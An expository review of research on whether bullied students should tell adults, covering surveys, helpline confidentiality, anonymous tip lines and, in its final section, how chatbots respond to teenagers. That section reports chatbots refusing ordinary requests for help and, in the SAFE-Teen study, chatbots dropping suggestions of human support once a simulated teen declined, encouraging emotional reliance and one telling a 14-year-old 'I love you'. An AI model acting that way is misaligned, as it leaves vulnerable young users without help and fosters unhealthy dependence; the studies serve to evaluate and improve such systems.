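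If 100 students like those in Rigby's survey told a teacher, the bullying would stop for about 29, decrease for 39 or 40, stay the same for 24 and get worse for 8. Among 100 students like those in the Youth Voice Project, things would get better for 38, stay the same for 35 and get worse for 27.

Much of this difference probably comes from who answered. The American figures cover only students who were often mistreated, and include students up to twelfth grade. Two-thirds of Rigby's students were under 13, and some had been bullied only "sometimes". The American question was also broader, since "things" can get worse even when the bullying doesn't, for example if a friend stops speaking to the student who told. Results like the Australian ones are probably a better guide for a ten-year-old teased by one classmate, and results closer to the American ones for a fifteen-year-old bullied daily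 by a group.

Bullying stops completely less often than either set of figures might suggest. Three of the surveys in Rigby's paper distinguish between bullying that stopped and bullying that only decreased. It stopped for 29 percent of students in Australia, 26 percent in England and 22 percent in Germany. Anyone, including a chatbot, who assures a bullied student that telling a teacher will end the bullying is promising too much.

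Johander and colleagues also found that students were less likely to see their situation improve if they were older, had been bullied more often or for longer, were also bullied online, or bullied others themselves. Students with friends in their class were more likely to see improvement. The boy in the changing-room case has several of these disadvantages. Only 3 percent of the variation in victims' answers was due to differences between schools. All the schools used the same program, though, and a school without one might do much worse.

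### Would things have improved anyway?

None of these figures measures the effect of telling, because researchers don't know what would have happened to the same students if they had kept quiet. Bullying varies from week to week, and students tend to tell when it is bad, so some would have seen an improvement whatever the teacher did. Others might have blamed telling for bullying that would have gotten worse anyway.

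Students who tell an adult also differ from those who don't in ways that bias comparisons between them. They tend to face more persistent bullying, which is harder to stop, so telling should look less effective than it is. But they also tend to be younger, and in research on 1,266 bullied students described in KiVa's *New study on reporting bullying*, students were more likely to tell an adult if their classmates defended victims or their teachers would not tolerate bullying. Younger students and students with such support probably had better prospects to begin with, which would make telling look more effective than it is. It is impossible to say which bias is larger.

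Because researchers cannot order bullied children to stay silent, they can instead follow students over time and compare those who told an adult with similar students who did not. In *Telling an adult at school about bullying*, Shaw, Campbell and colleagues (2019) surveyed bullied students at 12 schools and questioned 101 of them again a year later. Among the more severely bullied students, those who had told a member of staff were more likely to still be bullied, but they had fewer internalizing problems, such as anxiety and depression, than those who had not told.

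Telling may have comforted students without stopping the bullying. It is also possible that the worst cases were more likely both to reach a teacher and to continue, in which case telling may not have prolonged them. That makes the lower distress harder to explain, because students in the worst situations would probably be more distressed. The lower distress is encouraging, but a comparison of 101 students is limited evidence.

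A larger Finnish study had a better comparison group. Laninga-Wijnen, Huisman and colleagues (2025), in *Do Targeted Interventions Diminish Victimization?*, examined 274 cases at 20 KiVa schools. In each case a team of staff was supposed to meet with the victim, then with each bully, and then with the bullies together. The class teacher also asked a few kind classmates to support the victim. About two weeks later, 62 percent of victims said the bullying had stopped and 27 percent said it had decreased. (For 76 of the victims, staff had recorded no outcome, and the researchers filled the gap with statistical estimates.)

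The researchers could track up to 147 of these victims through the ordinary student surveys. They matched each one with a student who also reported being bullied but whose case the team had not handled. The two groups were similar in age, sex, anxiety, acceptance by classmates and how much they were bullied at the start. By the end of the school year, bullying had fallen no more for the students the school had tried to help than for the others.

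This is the best evidence against the idea that reporting bullying reliably fixes it, but it doesn't prove that the meetings were useless. The team asked about one particular case of bullying, while the survey asked about bullying by anyone, so a student could truthfully say in November that two girls had stopped and in April that someone else had started. Staff may also have taken on cases that were worse in ways the matching didn't account for. And the study compares students who received a formal intervention with students who didn't, rather than students who told an adult with students who stayed silent. Some of the matched students may have told a parent, or a teacher who dealt with it informally.

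Laninga-Wijnen and colleagues also describe a Dutch trial in which teachers formed a support group of six to eight children around the victim, including the bullies, the victim's friends and friendly classmates. At first, 84 percent of victims said that the bullying had decreased or stopped. By the end of the school year, however, victims with a support group reported more bullying than victims without one. In both countries, early success did not reliably predict lasting success. Rigby had suggested support groups as a way to deal with bullying by groups, citing assessments that found them highly successful.

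### What helps and what hurts

Students in the Youth Voice Project were clearer about what they wanted from adults than about whether telling worked. According to NetFamilyNews, the three most helpful things an adult at school could do were to listen, give advice on handling the situation, and check afterwards whether the behavior had stopped. Watching the bullies also helped. One student told the researchers that adults had watched and "the other people didn't go near me."

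*Targets of peer mistreatment* (2016) asked 3,305 frequently mistreated students about 14 ways adults responded. Showing care and concern was among the responses most often followed by an improvement. A teacher can do this immediately, before she knows whether the bullying can be stopped.

Things often got worse when adults ignored the problem, told students to stop tattling, told them to solve it themselves or said it would not happen if they behaved differently. A teacher who tells a boy to stop wearing a certain hat may mean to spare him trouble, but the boy hears that the bullying is his fault. In the American survey, talking to the whole class about the behavior or bringing in a speaker was also more likely to do harm than good. If only one student has been getting insults about her weight, her classmates will know who complained when the teacher gives a general talk about insults. In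 Australia, 42 percent of Rigby's students said that their teacher had spoken to the class.

Staff and students both support checking afterwards, but the evidence that it helps is weaker when victims judge the outcome than when staff do. Johander, Turunen and colleagues (2020), in *Different Approaches to Address Bullying in KiVa Schools*, concluded that success depended strongly on holding a follow-up meeting in every case, which was true of the staff's ratings. When victims judged the outcome, schools that held these meetings only occasionally had a success rate just 2 percentage points lower than schools that always held them, and the few schools that held none did no worse. A follow-up meeting may still be worth holding because it shows the student that someone remembers and gives the school a chance to find out if its first attempt failed.

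Whether the teacher is stern or gentle with the bullies seems to matter less. KiVa schools can either condemn the behavior and demand that it stop or, without blaming the bullies, try to make them feel for the victim. In the Finnish comparisons, neither approach was better overall, although an early trial found condemnation somewhat more effective in secondary schools. The teacher can therefore give some weight to what the student wants. If a girl wants the rumors to end but dreads getting someone put in detention, the gentler approach may suit her, and it will probably work about as well.

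There is less direct evidence on whether it helps to agree on the next steps with the student. NetFamilyNews recommends that parents listen calmly and work out a plan with their child. Citing the author Rosalind Wiseman, it warns that parents who charge into the school can make things worse and give the child another reason to avoid adults. This advice is the judgment of people who work with families, and none of the surveys measured its effect separately. But it fits many silent students' fear that an adult will take over. A father could ask his son whether he would rather speak to the coach himself, have his father email the coach, or wait until after Friday's game, so that the boy at least knows what to expect.

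Other students can help too. In the Youth Voice Project, students rated helpful actions by peers above helpful actions by adults. They valued classmates who spent time with them, talked to them, helped them get away or helped them tell an adult, and found it less helpful when classmates confronted the bully. In Human Rights Campaign's *What Kids Say Helps*, the fifth-graders said some of the worst things a classmate could do were to blame the victim and to make fun of them for asking for help.

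### When the first adult gets it wrong

A bad response can do more harm than a single missed chance to get help. A 15-year-old Chinese girl told Li and Hesketh that the head girl had told everyone else not to play with her. Her mother said she could play by herself, and her brother saw no problem either. She was crying almost every day. Her family may have seen nothing to fix because nobody had hurt her physically. But she had asked for help twice and learned both times that her distress did not matter.

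*A Victims’ Coping Strategies Model of School Bullying Coping* collected Chinese students' memories of being bullied. In one, a girl raised her hand during a lesson, but the teacher would not let her speak. The teacher later noticed that the girl was upset and told the bully not to be "mischievous" next time. In another, a student said they didn't report bullying because teachers' help had never changed anything. A different student remembered a math teacher who stepped in at once and stopped the bullying, so what students learn about telling an adult depends on the teacher.

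*Posttraining Outcomes, Acceptability, and Technology-Based Delivery of the STAC Bystander Bullying Intervention* (Midgett, Doumas and Buller, 2022), a paper on teacher training, cites earlier findings that students' later reporting depends on how teachers respond to their first report. Cortes and Kochenderfer-Ladd proposed that children also learn from watching how a teacher deals with other people's conflicts. If so, a teacher who rolls her eyes at one child's complaint may discourage the children watching from reporting their own. Davis wrote in *Psychiatric News* that children who get advice that doesn't work will not come back.

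Sometimes the school has acted and the student doesn't know. In Rigby's survey, 26 percent of victims could not say whether the school had contacted the bullies' parents. Midgett and colleagues train teachers to explain to students who report bullying that confidentiality may hide what the school is doing, and that the school often needs several reports before it can take serious action. A student who hears this is less likely to conclude that nobody cared.

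Schools could find out how often reporting bullying fails to help by asking students. In an EducationWorld interview, Stan Davis urged schools to add a question to their surveys: "If you told an adult, did things get better?" Most surveys measure how much bullying there is, which is little help in judging whether it is worth reporting.

### Is staying silent a reasonable choice?

A student who keeps quiet may be judging quite accurately whether telling an adult would help. In the Youth Voice Project, more than a quarter of students who told an adult at school said that things got worse. In Finland, where schools had trained teams and a written procedure, handling a case formally made no measurable difference by the end of the year. The student also knows things that surveys don't measure, such as how a particular teacher dealt with the last complaint. If the teacher laughed at it, the student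 is sensible not to tell him.

But a 27 percent chance of things getting worse is hard to interpret without knowing how often they get worse for students who say nothing. Almost half of the students in the Youth Voice Project had at some point done nothing about the bullying, and the article does not report how that turned out. It does show that confronting the bullies, which students often try instead of telling, had worse results than telling. Students probably underestimate how often telling works, because the class may never find out when a teacher quietly stops the bullying, but everyone sees it when a boy who told gets shoved into a locker the next day.

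Staying silent can also do more harm the longer it goes on. In Johander and colleagues' 2023 study, the odds that adults would fail to stop the bullying rose by about a quarter with each step on a five-step scale of how long it had lasted, from a week or two to many years. Part of this link may exist because bullying lasts longer when adults fail to stop it. Still, a student who waits until she can't bear it any longer may bring her teacher a harder problem than if she had told earlier. *Bullying and Cyberbullying in Childhood and Adolescence*, a review of the health effects, reports a small but consistent link between online bullying and later mental health symptoms across 27 studies that followed young people over time. Most of those affected do not develop a disorder, but the risk depends partly on how long the bullying lasts.

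Not telling also hurts other students. Committee for Children's *Why Don't Kids Report Bullying?* describes a catch-22 in which students don't tell because they don't see adults helping, and adults can't help with what they don't know about. Staying silent can be sensible for each student, but when they all do it, the bullies carry on. It would be unfair to expect a frightened twelve-year-old to solve this by going first. Adults are better placed to solve it, by handling the reports they do get well enough that students notice.

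Bullied students have better reasons to avoid telling a particular adult than to avoid telling anyone at all. Telling a parent was about as likely to improve things as telling someone at school, and much less likely to make them worse. Telling a friend was slightly safer than telling a parent. A student with good reason to distrust her teacher could therefore start with her aunt, who can listen without alerting the bullies and later help her decide whether to go to the school. That wouldn't work for a student with nobody safe at home, or for one in immediate danger, who may need an adult with the power to act that day.

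## What makes young people more willing to tell?

Teenagers are more willing to confide in an adult who promises to keep what they say private. Other things, such as anonymous reporting or a say in what happens next, probably help too, but the evidence for them is weaker. Most of the research measured what young people said they would do, and very little counted how many actually told someone.

The best experiment on privacy is Ford and colleagues' *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). The researchers played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. They randomly assigned each student to hear a version in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire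 about how they would behave with that doctor.

Among students who heard either promise, 46.5 percent were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or alcohol, and mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard none. The promises had a larger effect on whether students would come back:

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
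| Nothing | 53% |
| Private, with exceptions | 62% |
| Private, without exceptions | 72% |

An honest promise therefore achieved about half as much as an unlimited one, which no doctor could keep if a patient said she was about to kill herself. The ten-point difference is a real drawback of honesty. But the experiment ended before anyone could find out that the doctor had broken a promise, so it couldn't measure the harm that would do.

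Even when promised privacy, more than half of the students would not have disclosed the sensitive information. They were also responding to a recording of a stranger, and bullying wasn't one of the topics. The trial is good evidence that privacy matters to teenagers, but it can't show how many more bullied students would tell a teacher who promised them privacy.

### Fear that parents will find out

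*Confidentiality in health care* (Cheng and colleagues, 1993), an earlier survey of 1,295 high-school students, found that 25 percent would go without health care in some situations if their parents might find out. Fifty-eight percent had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 69 percent had concerns they wanted to keep from friends and classmates.

Students were more willing to tell the same person some things than others. Of those with a regular doctor or clinic, 86 percent would go there for a physical illness, but only 57 percent would go with a private question about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs. A bullied boy might likewise show the school nurse a bruise but say he fell.

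Young people still had this fear after the 1990s. *The courage to talk* (2018), the child-protection charity NSPCC's yearly review of its British helpline Childline, reports that some young people worried that if they told a professional, their parents would find out and be upset or angry. The review doesn't give the number who had this worry, but in 32,006 of Childline's 278,440 counseling sessions that year (about one in nine), the young person said Childline was the first place they had talked about the problem.

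### What Childline keeps private

Childline is a free phone and online service for people aged 18 and under. It held 171,320 counseling sessions in the year to March 2026, as LBC's *Social media apps mentioned thousands of times in Childline counselling sessions* reported. It offers conditional confidentiality, and Childline's *Our confidentiality promise* lists the conditions for children to read before they call. Counselors might need to tell someone else if:

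- the child asks them to
- they believe that the child's life or someone else's is in danger
- a person in a position of trust, such as a teacher or coach, is hurting the child and could hurt others
- the child says that they are seriously hurting another person
- another child is being hurt and can't tell anyone or doesn't understand what is happening
- the law requires it, for example for a court case.

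Being bullied isn't on the list, so a girl can describe months of insults without anyone phoning her school. But Childline gives planning to seriously hurt a bully as an example of something it might not keep private. It also tells children it's okay to talk to a counselor when they are angry at someone. So the boy in the changing-room case could say he hated the three boys and wanted to get back at them. A counselor would probably ask what he meant, and would consider telling someone if he described a plan to injure them.

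Childline's promise of confidentiality covers more than many teenagers would guess. Its *Ask Sam letter*, a reply on its advice page, says that counselors can keep quiet about stealing or taking drugs. They can also keep abuse private if the child doesn't want anyone else to know yet, although there are exceptions.

Publishing the exceptions lets a child hold something back. Childline wants children to have that choice, so that they can decide when to tell and "keep control" of their situation. A boy who isn't ready for the police to hear about his coach can start with something else and call again next week. If he learned about the exception only after naming the coach, he might never call again.

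### What happens when a helpline has to tell someone

Before Childline's counselors tell anyone else, they try to talk with the child about who would be best to tell and what might happen afterwards. If they can't, for example because the child has hung up, they send a message to the child's Childline account straight afterwards or the next day. They also ask whoever they told what was done. Counselors can see a caller's phone number or an online user's IP address, and may pass these on in an emergency.

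Childline counselors break a confidence in a small minority of cases. In 2017–18, Childline referred 4,278 children to outside agencies such as the police or children's services, about one for every 65 counseling sessions. Some of these children had asked for the referral, so counselors broke a confidence less often than that. Most referrals are about suicide. In 2024–25, suicidal thoughts and feelings were the main concern in 12 percent of sessions but 70 percent of referrals, according to NSPCC's *Childline delivering over 50 suicide counselling sessions a day*. Even among children who talked about suicide, 80 percent were not in immediate crisis.

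Kids Helpline, an Australian service for people aged 5 to 25, has a similar rule. Its counselors contact emergency services or another agency to protect a young person who is suffering significant harm or is at imminent risk of it. The charity that runs the service, yourtown, calls this a duty of care intervention. In 2025, Kids Helpline responded to 128,998 contacts and carried out 5,190 interventions, or about one for every 25 responses. Suicide attempts accounted for 36 percent of the interventions, according to The Daily Aus' *Kids Helpline contacts authorities 5,190 times in 2025*.

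Australian counselors may not be quicker to intervene than British ones. The figures are seven years apart, the Australian service also takes calls from young adults, and the two helplines count different things. But Kids Helpline's number has risen three and a half times since 2018, when it was 1,483. The helpline attributes this to more urgent and complex needs. If counselors had also become more cautious, that would have raised the number too.

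Other helplines also try to involve the child. MYH, a British helpline for young Muslims, says it acts only in what it considers an emergency and talks to the caller first. Staff at Ireland's Childline, a separate service, ask a child in immediate danger for identifying details so they can contact the police or the child-protection agency, according to The Irish Times' *Children contacting Childline report sexual abuse and suicidal thoughts, ISPCC says* (2026).

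A referral can be frightening even when it is justified. *Childline referrals* (Gill and Thomas, 2022) drew on interviews with young people whom Childline had referred and with its counselors' supervisors. Many of the young people had been scared and shocked by an emergency referral, but some also felt that somebody cared. One was surprised when the police came and later felt happy about their effort. Some got more support afterwards and talked more easily with their families, while others said nothing had changed. Gill and Thomas concluded that it helped when adults listened and included the young person in decisions.

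Young people who agree to an interview about a referral may be less angry about it than those who refuse. The interviews also can't show how many never contacted Childline again.

A helpline can also keep a confidence for too long. In June 2026, the NSPCC admitted that Childline had not passed on 37 high-risk contacts to the authorities quickly enough. All 37 fell within six months (Eichler, 2026, *NSPCC admits failing to report high-risk child contacts to councils*). They came from children in a category that includes physical and sexual abuse, neglect and suicidal thoughts (Winson, *NSPCC admits failing to pass on details relating to children*). Childline told children that its counselors had needed clearer guidance for difficult decisions, and that experienced staff would now be involved in these decisions.

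So a written list of exceptions isn't enough, even at a service with decades of practice, because someone still has to decide at one in the morning whether a child's life is in danger. Passing the concern on doesn't guarantee quick help. A manager at Childline told New Statesman (2026) that the service can wait weeks to hear what happened in a case it has raised with the police.

### Why schools promise less

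A teacher or school counselor usually can't promise as much privacy as a helpline. Childline warns children that teachers and other professionals may have to pass on things that Childline could keep private. Thirtyone:eight, a British charity that advises organizations on protecting children, says anyone concerned about a child's safety should tell the person responsible for handling such concerns, known as the safeguarding lead. So even a pupil's favorite teacher may tell at least one other adult what she said.

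School counselors in the United States also offer confidentiality with exceptions for serious danger. But they are mandated reporters, so when a student mentions abuse, they can't wait until the student is ready for others to know, as Childline's counselors sometimes can.

The stricter rule is reasonable because a school sees the child every day, knows his name and address, and can do something about the bullies, so it has less excuse for doing nothing. But students also find it harder to believe that a school counselor will keep what they say private, because the counselor works with their teachers. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, 68 percent of students had concerns about the privacy of a school health center.

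Staff can at least avoid surprising a student. Thirtyone:eight recommends explaining the limits of confidentiality when someone starts to share a concern. It suggests words such as "Just so you know, depending on what you tell me", followed by who else may need to hear it. If a teacher waits until the end, the student has already decided what to say without knowing who might be told. Students can also protect themselves by asking first. A girl could ask her counselor, "If someone told you that people were sending pictures of her around, who would you have to tell?" and decide after hearing the answer.

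### Reporting without giving a name

An anonymous reporting system lets students send a tip through an app, a website or a phone line without saying who they are. In principle, it removes the fear of retaliation and of being called a snitch, because nobody knows who told.

The best test of an anonymous reporting system took place in Miami-Dade County, Florida. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Say Something Anonymous Reporting System* (Hsieh and Heinze, 2023) compared 13 schools randomly assigned to the Say Something program with 16 that carried on as usual. Sandy Hook Promise, a group that works to prevent school violence, runs the program. Its staff hold a 30-to-40-minute assembly on spotting warning signs, telling a trusted adult and using the tip line. Operators take tips day and night and pass them to the school or the police. Most of the students surveyed were 11 to 14 years old.

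The first 19 schools joined in early 2019. Three months later, students at the Say Something schools were more confident about using an anonymous system and more likely to say they would use one. The answers of students at the other schools had not changed. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the program had just shown the Say Something students how to use the app.

After nine months, students at the Say Something schools also reported about 13.5 percent less exposure to bullying, fights, weapons and similar problems than at the start, a fall of a little under one incident in three months. Exposure at the other schools didn't change. But the Say Something schools had started with more violence, and unusually bad figures often improve on their own. The researchers had planned to check police and school records, but these were available only as yearly totals, which combined incidents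 from before and after the training.

In the ten schools that joined later, the program had no measurable effect on students' intention to report or their exposure to violence, though students became more confident about using the tip line and trusted people at school more. The good results on intention and violence therefore come from one set of schools. The pandemic closed the later schools soon after the training, and only about half of their students answered the second survey, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the program.

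### How useful are the tips?

Students at the 13 schools sent 128 tips between February 2019 and July 2020. The schools had about 11,000 students in total, so that is roughly one tip for every 86 students. Three schools had no tips. Seventeen tips were about bullying, 17 were about depression or anxiety, and 17 were about self-harm.

If 19 percent of these students were bullied in a year, as in the national survey, that would be about 2,000 students. Seventeen tips is very few by comparison, even allowing for the months when schools were closed. Some bullied students may have told an adult in person instead, which the assembly also encouraged. The tip counts come only from schools that had the program, so they can't show whether it led more students to tell an adult, either through a tip or in person.

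Hsieh and Heinze report that 89 percent of the tips were credible, but 65 percent were still open in the system when the researchers looked. The 41 tips with a recorded closing time took an average of 59 days to close. Schools had logged some action for 18 of the 39 closed tips that the researchers examined, most often a referral to counseling or a call to parents. Staff may have dealt with other tips and forgotten to update the system. But a girl who reports daily insults and hears nothing for two months will reasonably assume that nobody read her message.

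Only about 17 percent of the people who sent tips were writing about themselves, while 37 percent were writing about another student. Most of the rest gave no information about who they were. This makes sense for bullying, because leaving out a name doesn't hide a victim who was the only witness. But if thirty people saw a cruel post, any of them could have reported it. Anonymity therefore protects witnesses better than it protects many victims, so a bullied student may get more from it by asking a friend to send the tip.

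A larger set of tips suggests that these systems are most useful for suicide risk. AccuTrain's *Anonymous Reporting Does Prevent School Shootings* describes a study of Say Something tips from one southeastern state between 2019 and 2023. The researchers counted 1,039 mental health interventions, 109 imminent suicides averted and 38 acts of school violence prevented. The study had no comparison group, and it is hard to be sure that an act of violence would have happened without the tip.

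### Changing what students believe about telling

Many students think their classmates will despise them for telling an adult, but Boulton and colleagues found that students did not report disliking classmates who told. If the belief is mistaken, correcting it should be an easy way to get more students to tell.

A program called STAC tries to do this through teachers. It trains students who witness bullying to respond in four ways: distract the bully, report to an adult, keep the victim company, or gently confront the bully. In a 50-minute staff session, trainers ask teachers to guess whether most students think badly of those who report bullying, then share the research on that question. Teachers learn to tell students who report bullying that they did the right thing and that classmates are generally supportive.

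Midgett and colleagues tested the session on 17 teachers at one rural middle school. Afterwards the teachers knew more and felt more confident about handling bullying, and most said they were likely to use what they had learned. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't check what the teachers did the next time a student came to them, or whether any student had become less afraid of being called a snitch.

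Earlier studies of the student program did ask about behavior. After the training, 78 percent of elementary-school students said they had reported bullying to an adult, compared with 69 percent of middle-school students. The other three responses became more common with age; keeping the victim company, for example, rose from 76 to 90 percent. Older students were evidently at least as willing to help, but they preferred ways that didn't involve an adult.

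It would be misleading to compare those percentages with the lower share of bullied middle-school students who tell an adult at school (about half). The STAC students were reporting what happened to someone else, shortly after adults had taught them to. It is still unclear how many would have reported it without the training.

Correcting the belief could also backfire if a teacher exaggerates. It would be safer to tell a student that most classmates don't think less of someone who tells, but that the bully's friends might.

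### Letting the student choose whom to tell

Removing a student's reasons for staying silent may help more than adding reasons to speak. In *Why They Speak Up (or Don't)*, Schittenhelm, Weber and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 German teenagers who had experienced cybergrooming, in which an adult uses online contact to draw a minor into sexual activity. They asked whether the teenagers had told anyone and how strongly various reasons for and against telling had applied. Reasons against telling best predicted the decision, whether the listener was an adult or another teenager.

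Unlike the trials of promises and tip lines, this study asked teenagers about telling that had already happened. But they gave their reasons afterwards, and someone whose mother reacted kindly may forget how afraid he was of telling her. Cybergrooming also involves sexual shame and threats that most bullying doesn't, so the results may apply only partly to bullied students.

Seventy-three percent of the victims had told someone their own age, and 55 percent had told an adult. Schittenhelm and colleagues cite research on sexual abuse in which young people often told a friend first, and the friend then encouraged them to tell an adult. An adult who insists on being told immediately may cut out the talk with a friend that would have made telling an adult possible.

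Helplines let children choose which adult to tell. A 14-year-old girl with suicidal thoughts told Childline that her father was always too busy to listen and her stepmother didn't believe in mental illness, so telling her to talk to them would not have helped. In NSPCC's *Young people's experiences of suicidal thoughts and feelings* (2025), she asks the counselor to speak instead to her social worker, whom she likes but can't find the words to talk to. Childline's counselors can pass on a message like this or help the child practice saying it.

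What adults do after a student tells them matters as much as who listens. In the same briefing, a 15-year-old boy describes three years of bullying by a group who had just pulled down his pants at break. He had told his parents, and they had met with the school, which told him to keep away from the bullies. He couldn't, because they came after him. If someone at the meeting had asked him whether the plan would work, he could have said it wouldn't.

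The case for letting students choose whom to tell and what happens next rests on interviews, helpline practice and the common fear of losing control. No trial has yet compared students who made those choices with students who didn't. A child in immediate danger can't always decide whether an adult gets involved, but can help decide how. For most bullying there is time to ask, "Who would you want to know about this, and what would you want them to do?"

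## How should a chatbot encourage a bullied student to tell an adult?

A chatbot should ask questions before it gives advice, suggest adult help again even after the student says no, and press harder as the danger grows. Most of the professionals and parents researchers have interviewed want something like this. Researchers don't seem to have studied whether this approach leads bullied students to tell anyone, so the case for it relies heavily on professional judgment and evidence about human listeners.

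### What people who work with young people want

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 American practitioners, including social workers, educators, therapists and psychologists. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from young people in trouble, and two real chatbot replies to each message. In one message, a 12-year-old asked how to take food from a grocery store. In another, a 14-year-old asked what to buy a boyfriend who was turning 33.

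The practitioners thought a chatbot could do harm by refusing to answer, which many safety tests count as a success. One described a student who has always felt alone, finally asks for support, doesn't get it, and concludes that "you can never reach out". If a bullied student has told nobody else, a chatbot that says "I can't help with that" would be refusing him the first time he tries to tell anyone.

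Most of the practitioners wanted a chatbot to ask about the situation before giving advice. They also thought many replies were too long. One said children would probably stop reading after the first paragraph. Another wanted the trusted adult or school counselor at the top of any list, because that person could help most easily.

A majority thought a chatbot should connect young people with human help and not try to replace it. One called this being "a bridge to humans". They disagreed about how much else it should do. One didn't want these conversations to happen in ChatGPT at all. Others thought a chatbot was better than nothing for a child with nobody to turn to, and could at least suggest deep breaths.

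The practitioners also cared about word choice. One warned against mentioning that school staff are mandated reporters, because this would "probably terrify a kid" and could stop the child from seeking help. Another said that young people often play down what is happening to them and will back away from a word like "abuse". The same may be true of "bullying". If a boy writes that some guys "mess with" him, a chatbot can use his words at first instead of calling it bullying.

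Cha and colleagues list bullying among the risks they covered, but none of the 12 messages they used was about it, so applying their findings to bullied students takes some guesswork. Each example was one message and one reply, so the practitioners couldn't see a chatbot ask a question and then use the answer. The researchers also chose pairs of replies for their differences, so the interviews don't measure how often chatbots refuse or ramble. No young people took part. The replies came from models available in mid-2025.

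Parents want some of the same things. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 12 simulated exchanges to 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. In one, a child wants to go up on the roof to look at the stars. The child may or may not know how dangerous that is, and the parents wanted chatbots to look into unclear intentions like this. A bullied student who asks "How do I fight back?" could likewise be asking about self-defense, a good comeback or revenge.

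The parents also wanted chatbots to hand children over to human support, but they were more comfortable with refusals than the practitioners were, as long as the chatbot explained them. Most wanted an immediate alert when their child raised a sensitive topic, which a student who is hiding the bullying from her parents would probably hate.

### What OpenAI wants ChatGPT to do

In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the principles commit ChatGPT to four things with users aged 13 to 17:

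- putting safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals
- encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treating teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults
- being open about what they can expect.

When a conversation becomes riskier, ChatGPT should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to seek trusted offline support. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency or crisis services.

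Teenagers have less say than adults over what ChatGPT recommends. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says that the instructions for adults balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy. For teenagers, OpenAI adds further safeguards and encouragement to seek real-world support. An adult who writes "don't tell me to see a doctor" has a stronger claim to be left alone than a 14-year-old who writes "don't tell me to tell a teacher". But repeating advice that the 14-year-old has just rejected would be condescending.

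OpenAI also tells its models to take extra care with "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior", but the announcement doesn't define extra care. A sensible reading would distinguish hiding a danger from delaying a conversation. If a boy wants an excuse for a split lip so that his mother won't find out he is being beaten up, ChatGPT shouldn't write it. If a girl says she isn't ready to tell her mother about some name-calling, ChatGPT can respect that and ask who else she might talk to.

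OpenAI still listed the principles among its protections in a later statement supporting a California bill on AI and young people. The principles describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but they aren't proof that the models behave that way.

### What chatbots do when a teenager says no

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of OpenAI's principles. The study ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a teenager simulated by another AI model, in situations written by clinicians. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot received an added instruction, derived from the principles, saying that the user was 13 to 17 and should get support from trusted people.

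To find out what a refusal changes, the researchers copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot suggested outside help. The teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. The copies were identical until that answer, so any consistent difference afterwards came from it.

Without the added instruction, chatbots were 17.6 percentage points more likely to fail on emotional dependence if the teenager declined help. Failing meant encouraging the teenager to rely on them or doing nothing to reduce that reliance. The instruction, a short text telling the chatbot that it was talking to a teenager and how to respond, cut the difference to 1.6 points.

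Judged by the worst version of each situation, the chatbots fully met the standard on emotional dependence only about 18 percent of the time with the instruction, compared with 4 percent without it. Another 67 percent of the ratings with the instruction were "partial", and 15 percent were failures, down from 54 percent without it.

Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they wrote before each reply. In 6 percent of the cases examined, the chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but skipped or postponed a step that the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had said no. One chatbot wrote that the user didn't want to tell anyone or call anywhere, "so chatbot won't push resources". The automated judge marked 68 percent of the replies in these cases as failures.

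In one of the published conversations, a chatbot without the added instruction talks with a simulated 14-year-old who has talked to it every night for ten months. The chatbot suggests telling someone trustworthy how much these conversations matter. When the teenager refuses, it replies, "You don't have to tell anyone else right now", and never raises the idea again. After several more requests, it writes "I love you."

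These results come from simulated conversations scored by another AI model. When clinicians scored a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed, for example about how far to probe for risks without introducing new worries. None of the 22 criteria is specifically about bullying. The study also didn't measure whether a real teenager would close the app if the chatbot kept pushing, which is the main danger of pushing.

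### Does trust in a chatbot lead to human help?

A chatbot that a student trusts might persuade her to talk to someone, or it might make her feel she doesn't need to. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied what makes teenagers trust a chatbot. They asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two short conversations about classmates ignoring a student's ideas for a group project.

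In one conversation, the chatbot talked like a friend, saying that it cared, was always there to listen and had the student's back. In the other, it was polite and more impersonal, pointed out that AI has no feelings, and talked about what helps students in general. More adolescents preferred the friendly chatbot, while parents were more likely than their children to prefer the impersonal one.

On five-point scales, adolescents rated the friendly chatbot 3.95 on average for trust and the other 3.64. The gap in emotional closeness was much wider, 3.62 to 2.83. Kim and colleagues report that adolescents found the two about equally helpful, but the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a larger gap than for trust.

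The adolescents who preferred the friendly style had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the impersonal style or liked both. Many bullied students have the same problems, so a friendly chatbot is the most likely to win their trust but also the most likely to feel like a substitute for the friends they lack.

But the study can't show whether it would become one. The adolescents only read the conversations, and the chatbot didn't suggest telling an adult in either of them. The friendly version also combined two things that a company could separate, since a chatbot can say "that sounds awful" without adding "I'm always here for you". Sympathy alone might earn much of the trust, but the experiment didn't test that.

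A friend who hears about the bullying can help the student tell an adult, as when Anna's friends in Gansu walked her to the teachers' office. A chatbot can encourage a student to go but cannot go with her. A friend may also get worried enough to tell someone herself, or tired enough of hearing about the bullying to say that something has to change, whereas a chatbot will keep listening however often the student repeats the same complaint.

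Students who confide in a chatbot don't necessarily go on to confide in a person. In the RAND study, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one they were using it, so few people around them could ask what it had said.

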